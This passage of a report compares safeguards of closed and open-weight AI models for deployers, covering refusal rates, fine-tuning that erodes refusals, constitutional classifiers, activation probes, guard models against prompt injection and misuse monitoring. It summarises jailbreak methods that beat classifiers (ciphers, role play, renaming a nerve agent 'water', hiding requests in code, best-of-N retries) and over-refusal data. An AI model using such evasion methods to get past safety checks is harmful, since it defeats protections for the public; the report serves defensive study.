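The British and American institutes found the same weakness in a stronger model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, though the network had no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards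 to measure those models' full ability, so the assessment cannot show whether the American products would have refused.

AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a cyber task, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeat attempts. A model that refuses a request nine times out of ten will probably comply at least once if someone asks twenty times, and on a self-hosted model nobody tracks repeated attempts unless the deployer does.

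Chinese open-weight models seem to have become better at refusing openly malicious requests. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of such requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Ten months later, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The two models come from different developers and were tested differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

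### Openness and the developer's choices

Most of these studies compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, which makes it hard to tell whether openness or the developer's priorities explain the gap. BioTIER helps because it covers 52 models from ten developers, including open-weight models from OpenAI and Meta. Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asked each model 398 questions that it should refuse to answer for a general user. They asked each question ten times and counted blocks by a vendor's filter as refusals.

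| Model | Weights | Risky biology questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 series | Closed | about 9–12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B refused as often as the company's small closed model, GPT-5 mini, and about eight times as often as DeepSeek-V3.1. Several closed models refused less often than gpt-oss-120B. Refusal rates for Anthropic's models ranged from 28.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 96.4% for Sonnet 4.6. A deployer that switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to gpt-oss-120B would lose nothing on this measure, but one that switched from Claude Opus 4.8 would lose about half the refusals.

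No open-weight model in BioTIER scored close to the best closed models, but Reflection later ran the same questions on 13 open-weight models and found higher scores. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the questions, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

The two scores for gpt-oss-120B differ by 14 points, which shows the risk of comparing figures across studies. Reflection used different models as judges and ran each question three times instead of ten. Its results are more useful as a ranking, and both rankings put gpt-oss well ahead of the Chinese open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce the use of classifiers, but it can still train refusals as thoroughly as it likes.

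### Losing refusals by accident

A closed model's refusals can change without the deployer doing anything. Marshall and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twice within weeks and found that its refusal rate on risky questions had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A self-hosted model stays the same until the deployer changes it, but deployers often do. Intercom and Pinterest, for example, trained open-weight models further on their own data.

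Such fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 customer emails that its staff answered well. In every example, the staff did what the customer asked. Training adjusts the weights to fit these replies, and because none of them is a refusal, nothing in the data trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and testing them on 330 harmful requests. The share of responses that a judge model rated maximally harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat. It rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so staying with a vendor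 did not prevent the loss. Both models are old, and the figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a current model.

The size of the effect is also hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety scores. A deployer that tests one fine-tuned version and then trains another on slightly newer data cannot rely on the first test result.

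Developers face a milder form of the problem. Reflection trained Beam's safety behaviour in a separate copy of the model, then trained the final model to imitate both that copy and another specialised in skills such as coding. When the two were combined, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% in relative terms, while answers to harmless requests rose by 9.9%. Reflection detected this trade-off because it measured both rates at every stage.

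The retailer can do the same on a smaller scale. It can test the model on a fixed set of harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and agent tasks before and after each round of fine-tuning. It can also mix refusals into its own training data, which Qi and colleagues found reduced the damage without fully undoing it. Reflection's 1.6% suggests that safety examples can be a small share of the training set, although Reflection chose its examples far more carefully than a retailer is likely to.

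Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, is the other common change. It uses no new training examples, so the risk is that general damage to the model will also affect refusals. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested compressed models for toxicity, privacy, fairness and other qualities. Models stored at 4 bits per weight largely matched the originals, but quality fell markedly at 3 bits.

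CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which appears to be the version Z.ai itself serves, and confirmed that it matched the developer's published scores in science and mathematics. In that check, CAISI did not compare the model's refusals before and after quantisation. It also did not measure refusals in a 4-bit version, which a deployer might use to fit the model on a cheaper machine.

### The cost of refusing too much

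Some deployers would welcome fewer refusals. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to attacks in real time. An analyst who wants to know what a piece of malware does has to show it to the model, and the request can look much like an attacker's. Attackers, meanwhile, can use unrestricted models.

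Defenders have already used open-weight models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

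BioTIER included 144 harmless biology questions to measure needless refusals, and most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most risky questions, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The needless refusals clustered around topics close to the dangerous ones, so a virologist would encounter them far more often than a botanist. However, a model can refuse many risky questions without refusing this many harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28-point rise left its answers to harmless questions almost unchanged, and Beam answered 97.2% of them in Reflection's run.

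Measurements of over-refusal can contradict each other. *RefusalBench*, another biology test, lists the open-weight Kimi K2.6 as one of nine models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous prompts, and reports that it also refuses 91% of harmless ones. In BioTIER, the same model refused fewer than 30% of the risky questions and nearly none of the harmless ones. The prompts, the settings or the definition of refusal must differ in some important way. A laboratory choosing a model would learn more from an afternoon of testing with its own questions than from either score.

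General scores can also leave out the difficult requests in security work and virology, where the same request can be harmful or legitimate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. It deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Like CAISI, it tests closed models through their vendors' services and open-weight models without classifiers.

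Most businesses rarely receive requests that a model should refuse. A question about a broken lamp will not trigger a refusal from any model, and the retailer could probably run its agent for months without seeing a justified one. Refusal training also does nothing about the requests that would cost the retailer money. A false claim that a parcel never arrived contains nothing harmful for the model to refuse, so the retailer has to rely on its rule about staff approval. Refusals protect the retailer from the occasional customer who tries to get instructions for a weapon, or a screenshot of the shop's assistant providing them.

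### Training that resists tampering

A developer can't recall weights after releasing them, so it has to strengthen a model's safeguards beforehand. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers have been looking for safeguards that would survive an attempt to train them away.

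One approach simulates attacks during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusts the original so that such fine-tuning is less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat defences of this kind. An attacker with the weights can also keep trying, indefinitely, attacks that the developer did not think to test.

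Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals does not expose that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Marshall and colleagues recommend this approach for BioTIER's most dangerous category, which they describe as a tiny fraction of biological knowledge.

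Beam, a current model, falls far short of that standard. Reflection filtered Beam's training data for personal information and sexual content, and says it will add filters aimed at individual harms later. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models and about twice SecureBio's benchmark for human experts. Its refusals are among the strongest in any open-weight model, but they are the only safeguard preventing users from getting that knowledge from the model.

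Filtering is likely to work less well against cyberattacks. Reflection excluded malware source code and collections of exploits from Beam's training data, but Beam solved 9 of 14 easy hacking challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. Finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, and a developer cannot remove that skill without making the model worse at programming.

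Even in biology, filtering offers less protection when a model is used as an agent. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model retrieved it with a search tool.

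## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A vendor's classifiers can still stop a model from giving harmful help when its refusal training fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is an early detailed account of how such classifiers work. It describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

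### From a written policy to a blocked answer

The system starts with a policy in plain English, which Anthropic calls a constitution, listing the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes naming common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed list, the classifiers would block far more harmless questions.

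Anthropic then generated training examples from the policy. A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic also translated and paraphrased the examples or wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new jailbreaks from descriptions of old ones. To reduce false alarms, the team added harmless text from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the policy and generate a new training set.

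The team used this data to fine-tune two models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers. It also blocks prompts that set up a secret code for the answer, because the output classifier might not recognise an encoded recipe.

The output classifier checks the answer as it streams to the user. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the stream. The user has already seen everything up to that point, so the classifier needs to recognise a dangerous answer early. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also interrupts more harmless answers.

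The software around a classifier can fail too. A bug in Anthropic's system let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so one tester seemed to have beaten the system. A self-hoster connecting a guard model to its own server could easily make a similar mistake.

### What the first system stopped and what it cost

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get a prototype protected by classifiers to answer ten weapons-related questions. Nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which was too much for a usable product.

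Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, focused on chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and less than 5% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. With a sample of 5,000 conversations, the increase in refusals could be due to chance, but it was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

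Anthropic also let the public attack a protected model for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), none of the 339 participants got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Methods that worked included ciphers, role play and replacing the name of the nerve agent soman with "water". The participants had an easier task than real attackers would, because an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week.

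Even a classifier that lets some harmful answers through can obstruct a project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, which assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, so the tests concentrated on finding one.

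### Cheap checks first, expensive checks when needed

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a long piece of code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings". A classifier that received only the answer would label it harmless.

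*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate checks with one classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new design, about half the rate of the old one (13 in 695,000). But the new design needed 50% more computation, because a larger classifier had to process every answer.

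A cascade of two classifiers reduced the cost of screening. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads only to another check. About 10% of exchanges went on to the larger classifier. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the cost to 28% of the original system's, with about the same resistance to attack as the single large classifier.

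### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

The next saving came from removing the small classifier altogether. As a language model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A probe is a small detector trained to find patterns in them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates the probability of harm as

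p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns in training, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

The main model already computes the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. A single odd token can produce a misleading score, so the team trained its probe on averages over 16 tokens.

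Anthropic's finished system checks all traffic with the probe, sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and then combines the two scores. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without applying its decisions, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

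Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% fall from the original 0.38%. The improvement due to the new design was probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues also report that their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The fall from that figure is about a third.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google uses probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The probe classifies the clear cases as harmful or harmless and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as using the language model alone and made slightly fewer errors, although the margins of error overlapped.

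The simplest probe averaged its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request within hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changed the average. This probe missed 99% of such attacks. The probe Google chose averages scores over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which reduced the misses to 3%.

Google had less success with disguised attacks. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and the language model missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the prompt based on how the system responds.

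### OpenAI's classifiers and the people who broke them

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. For the two most capable models in the family, detectors monitor the model's activations as it answers. If they find signs of harm, the system pauses the stream while a second check examines the text, then blocks the answer or resumes it. Separately, a fast classifier checks whether each conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes relevant text to a "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the text with OpenAI's written policy and can block it.

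On deliberately difficult examples, the system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cyber ones. The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI had given the institute the exact policy wording, the safety reasoner's reasoning and live classifier results, which ordinary attackers don't have. OpenAI then worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

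OpenAI kept this design for its next model, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. On BioTIER, the biology test described earlier, Astra refused 82.9% of the risky questions with its safeguards on, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best comparison for a self-hoster is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which refused 47.1% with no classifier. Part of the gap between gpt-oss-120B and Astra is due to refusal training, which OpenAI strengthened considerably for Astra.

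The same safeguards greatly hinder security professionals. Companies often build a small working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real before fixing it. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security, especially during long agent runs.

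### Which harms these systems cover

These classifiers all target a few severe harms. Anthropic's published tests concern weapons, Google's probes look for cyber misuse, and OpenAI's misuse monitor covers biological, chemical and cyber risks. Without these classifiers, the retailer would probably notice only that fewer harmless requests failed.

Without these classifiers, the public is less protected from malicious insiders as well as malicious customers. Anyone can download the weights, but the strongest open models need hardware that few individuals own. An insider at a company with eight B200 GPUs can use a model that a home computer could not run.

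One newer OpenAI system does protect the deployer. For Astra, OpenAI monitors agents for actions the user did not ask for, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting files. The monitor examines the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff. If the retailer's agent started sending out the customer list, this monitor might stop it.

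OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss harmful behaviour or intervene too late, because it runs alongside the agent without delaying each action. OpenAI also does not apply the monitor to Astra in its Chat Completions interface, so deployers who use that interface would not lose this kind of monitoring by switching to a self-hosted model.

### Guard models that a self-hoster can run

A self-hoster can install a guard model next to its main model. Meta's Llama Guard labels harmful prompts and answers, and its much smaller Prompt Guard looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Alternatives include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which has a version that checks answers as they stream, and Mistral's Shieldstral. Cloud companies also sell filters that work with models running elsewhere, but using these filters usually means sending the text to the cloud company, which defeats the purpose for a hospital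 or bank that chose self-hosting for privacy.

Deployers write their own policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead of relying on fixed categories, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks that policy. The retailer could write a rule against answers that reveal another customer's address and change it the next day without retraining the model.

OpenAI describes the safety reasoner in its own service as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, so self-hosters can get something close to one stage of a vendor's system. On ToxicChat, a public moderation test, OpenAI reports F1 scores of 79.9% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard and 81.3% for its internal reasoner. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. ToxicChat does not measure how well either model would catch an expert asking about pathogens. Self-hosters don't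 get OpenAI's detailed internal policy or the detectors that decide which text the reasoner checks.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A deployer with years of moderated customer messages may therefore be better off training its own classifier.

Independent tests show that guard models can fail badly outside the conditions they were built for. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested several on prompt injection against web agents, which operate websites for their users. They used web pages they had made, real sites with fake pop-ups, and two published attack collections, VPI-Bench and EIA. The table gives the recall of four guards, the share of attacks each one detected.

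| Guard model | Study's own pages | Fake pop-ups | VPI-Bench | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-Vision-11B | 1.4% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 21.8% |
| Prompt-Guard-1-86M | 93.4% | 33.1% | 64.4% | 10.8% |
| Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 92.8% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 98.4% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 93.7% |

Prompt-Guard-2 caught nearly all the attacks in the EIA test but missed nearly all of them in the other three, so a deployer that tested it only on EIA would have thought it excellent. The older Prompt-Guard-1 appears to do well on the study's own pages, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 81% of the harmless pages.

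Part of the explanation is probably what each guard receives. Chen and colleagues injected ordinary instructions, of the kind people give chatbots, into their own pages. A guard can identify such an instruction as suspicious only by comparing it with the user's request. WebAgentGuard, which the team built to detect these injections, receives that request along with the page's text and a screenshot. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, which such instructions usually lack.

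The first column favors WebAgentGuard because its training pages came from the same process as the test pages. The other three columns are a fairer test, and it did well in all of them. Adding it to a web agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the share of successful attacks on Amazon pages from 31.7% to 1.7%. The guard checks each page while the agent works out its next action, so it adds little delay. When it flags a page, the system asks the user whether to continue.

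### Why most alerts are false

When attacks are rare, most of a guard's alerts can be false alarms even if it has high recall. Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 emails a month and 1 in 10,000 is an attack. Its guard detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It catches nine of the ten attacks but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless emails, so only about 1 alert in 112 is a real attack.

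The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of emails that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising d to 100% would barely help, because the retailer would then have ten real alerts among about 1,010. Cutting f to 0.05% would leave about 50 false alarms, and 15% of alerts would be real. That is why Anthropic and Google put so much effort into reducing false alarms. When Google chose its probe's threshold, it weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

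Published tests can hide the problem, because they often contain as many attacks as harmless examples. In the pop-up test, 91% of WebAgentGuard's alerts were correct, but nearly half the pages contained an attack. The study's figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 8% on harmless pages. At that rate, if one page in 10,000 contained an attack, only about 1 alert in 900 would be correct.

A cascade can reduce false alarms as well as cost. Suppose the retailer sends its 1,009 flagged emails to a second classifier that also flags 90% of the real attacks but only 5% of the false alarms. About 8 attacks and 50 false alarms remain, so 14% of alerts are now real, but the system misses one more attack. These figures hold only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less similar than those of two separate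 classifiers, which is a good reason to combine different types.

The retailer also has to decide what happens when the classifier flags an email. Blocking every flagged email would leave about 1,000 innocent customers a month without an answer. The retailer could instead send those emails to staff, about 33 a day, or let the agent reply without access to refunds and customer records. Restricting the agent's access costs less than staff review and still limits what an attacker can achieve.

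### Should developers publish their classifiers?

An attacker who downloads a guard model can test millions of prompts against it in private. The attacker can also use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would lower its score. Attacking a vendor's classifiers is slower, since every attempt goes through the vendor's service and could get the attacker's account closed. The UK institute's quick success against GPT-5.6 suggests that inside information helps, though its testers are also unusually skilled. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to avoid giving attackers such information.

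Publishing a guard model also lets outsiders find its faults before attackers exploit them. Chen and colleagues could measure Prompt-Guard-2's failures because Meta had published the model. Deployers can then retrain a weak guard on their own data or replace it. Without published guards, self-hosters would have to build their own, and many would probably go without.

A self-hoster can regain some secrecy by fine-tuning a public guard model on private examples, or by giving gpt-oss-safeguard an unpublished policy. This makes attacks harder, but an attack developed against the public version may still work on the altered one.

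### Detectors that need the weights

A company that runs a model's weights itself can also record the activations and train its own probes on them. Customers of a closed model cannot do this because the vendor's service returns text but not activations.

The retailer would first collect examples of the behaviour it wants to catch, along with harmless examples that resemble it. It would run both sets through its model, save the activations and train a probe on them to distinguish the two sets. It would then set a threshold using emails left out of the training data. Google's results suggest including very long documents in the tests. Anthropic's probe worked better when it used every layer of the model instead of a few. The retailer may also need to modify its serving software to expose the activations.

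A probe of this kind could target refund fraud or injected instructions, which the vendors' misuse classifiers do not cover. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the results from Anthropic and Google concern weapons and cyber misuse. The retailer would also need enough real examples of fraud, which a small company may not have.

Each probe fits one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its detectors separately for each model because activation patterns differ. If the retailer fine-tunes its model or stores the weights at lower precision, it should test the probe again and may have to retrain it. Customers of a hosted open-weight service usually can't build probes, because the activations stay on the host's machines.

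## Monitoring of use, account bans and fixes after release

Most classifiers judge a single exchange or conversation, so they can miss misuse that shows only across many of them. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. Each failed attempt may look like an odd question on its own. Someone counting the attempts could step in after 20, when the attacker's chance of having succeeded is only 18%. A vendor can count them because every customer's traffic passes through its servers.

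### What a vendor can see across accounts

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators start from an alert from a detection tool, a report from its enforcement staff, a tip from a partner, or something they find in public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and sometimes warn governments and other companies.

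Investigators often have to show that several accounts belong to one group. Anthropic did this with rival AI developers that were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Some of these involved having Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which many honest customers also do. Anthropic linked the accounts through their identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. In some of the campaigns, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

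This kind of monitoring can also protect the deployer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The criminals stole API keys, the codes that give a company's software access to a model, during break-ins. They used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such traffic at first looks to the vendor like the customer's own.

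Those three weeks show that monitoring can be slow even when a vendor has specialists. The same report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of copying by a rival. That is encouraging, but the report would not include attackers who escaped notice.

### Two influence operations, from investigation to ban

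On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one that appeared to operate from Russia and one from Iran. Both groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so its location check had already failed to block the first group.

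According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The reports covered a fake think tank in Latin America that employed local researchers, who apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

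OpenAI compared these claims with public evidence. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such school event, and a Polish news report about it had provoked a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Other claims were false, and the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI found signs of a connection to a Russian organisation reported to be a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not formally attribute the campaign to anyone.

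The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets. The earliest was from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for more than a year when OpenAI announced the bans. Neither Antoniuk nor NPR explains what first drew OpenAI's attention to either group.

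If the Russian operators had run an open-weight model on their own computer, the forged documents and the school event would still have been public, and fact-checkers would still have challenged some of the false claims. But the internal reports, which linked a Peruvian school event and a think tank to the same Russian team, would have stayed on that computer. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI to save themselves work and that "it helped get them caught".

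### An operation that could use other models

Something close to this hypothetical happened in October 2025, when a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

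OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that the user's other reports described a large operation that ran open-weight models locally. According to one report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing shows that either model helped with the Takaichi campaign. OpenAI did find hashtags and memes online that matched the user's description, but few people had viewed them.

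The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, and OpenAI found out only because the user came back for help with editing. In its account of another operation, OpenAI wrote that assessing the impact would require information from the operators of any open-source models involved, but when attackers run the model themselves, only they could supply that information.

Groups like these don't need the lamp retailer's server, since they can download the same weights, so the retailer's switch hides very little state propaganda from the vendor. But the vendor can no longer see misuse of the retailer's own system, perhaps by a customer who keeps probing the support agent or a thief with an employee's password. That leaves only the retailer to look for it.

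### Deciding who gets risky capabilities

A vendor can also give different customers different levels of protection on the same model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Any commercial customer can use Fable, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* restricts Mythos to approved partners. OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals is similar. The vendor can withdraw access from a partner that abuses it.

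A vetting programme lets a vendor loosen its safeguards for people with a good reason to need it. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose one level of refusal training for everybody, because once the weights are public, a criminal gets the same model as a hospital's security team, and the developer can't take it back from either.

A self-hoster can still check its own users. The retailer can make customers log in before the agent discusses an order, and a security company can restrict a model with weaker refusals to named analysts. A location check achieves little alone, because users can get around it with a VPN, as the Russian operators did. Approving a known organisation is a stronger check, but someone who stole that organisation's key would still pass it.

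### Logs and alerts that a deployer can build

For each email, the retailer can record the sender, the time, the model version, the guard model's score and whether the model refused. It needs a separate log for the agent's actions, such as refunds. The retailer can then set alerts for patterns across emails, which produce far fewer false alarms than alerts for single emails.

Suppose again that the retailer's guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, or about 1,000 a month. If about 33,000 customers each send three emails a month and the guard's errors are independent, it will flag two or more emails from only about ten of those customers. If an attacker sends 20 variations of a hidden instruction and the guard has a 90% chance of detecting each one, it will flag about 18. The retailer's staff could therefore start by reviewing senders flagged more than once, of whom only about ten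 a month would be innocent customers.

The real number would be higher, because a customer whose ordinary emails resemble attacks will trigger the guard repeatedly. An attacker could also use a new email address for every message. The retailer can catch some of these attackers by looking for messages with nearly identical wording, or for accounts that share a delivery address or payment card.

Many companies with a security department already monitor employees for signs of theft or sabotage, and they can extend this to an internal AI assistant. An alert might go out when an account suddenly sends ten times its usual number of requests, or when somebody logs in from a new country and asks for network passwords. A self-hoster has an advantage over a vendor here because it knows, without having to ask, which employee is on holiday and which team has permission to test for security flaws.

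### What the deployer cannot see

Suppose an attacker emails 500 versions of the same hidden instruction, five to each of 100 retailers. If all the retailers use one vendor, the vendor's staff can find the pattern after the first few dozen emails and block the rest. If each retailer runs its own model, each sees five strange emails and has no reason to think that 99 other companies received them too.

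The retailers could warn one another, and vendors' published reports also help. Anthropic's September report lists the names of malicious programs and other technical traces, and Anthropic hopes that other developers will use its findings to recognise similar attacks. But some of the activity in that report dates from the previous December. A vendor can act the day it learns of an attack, while a self-hoster may first read about it months later.

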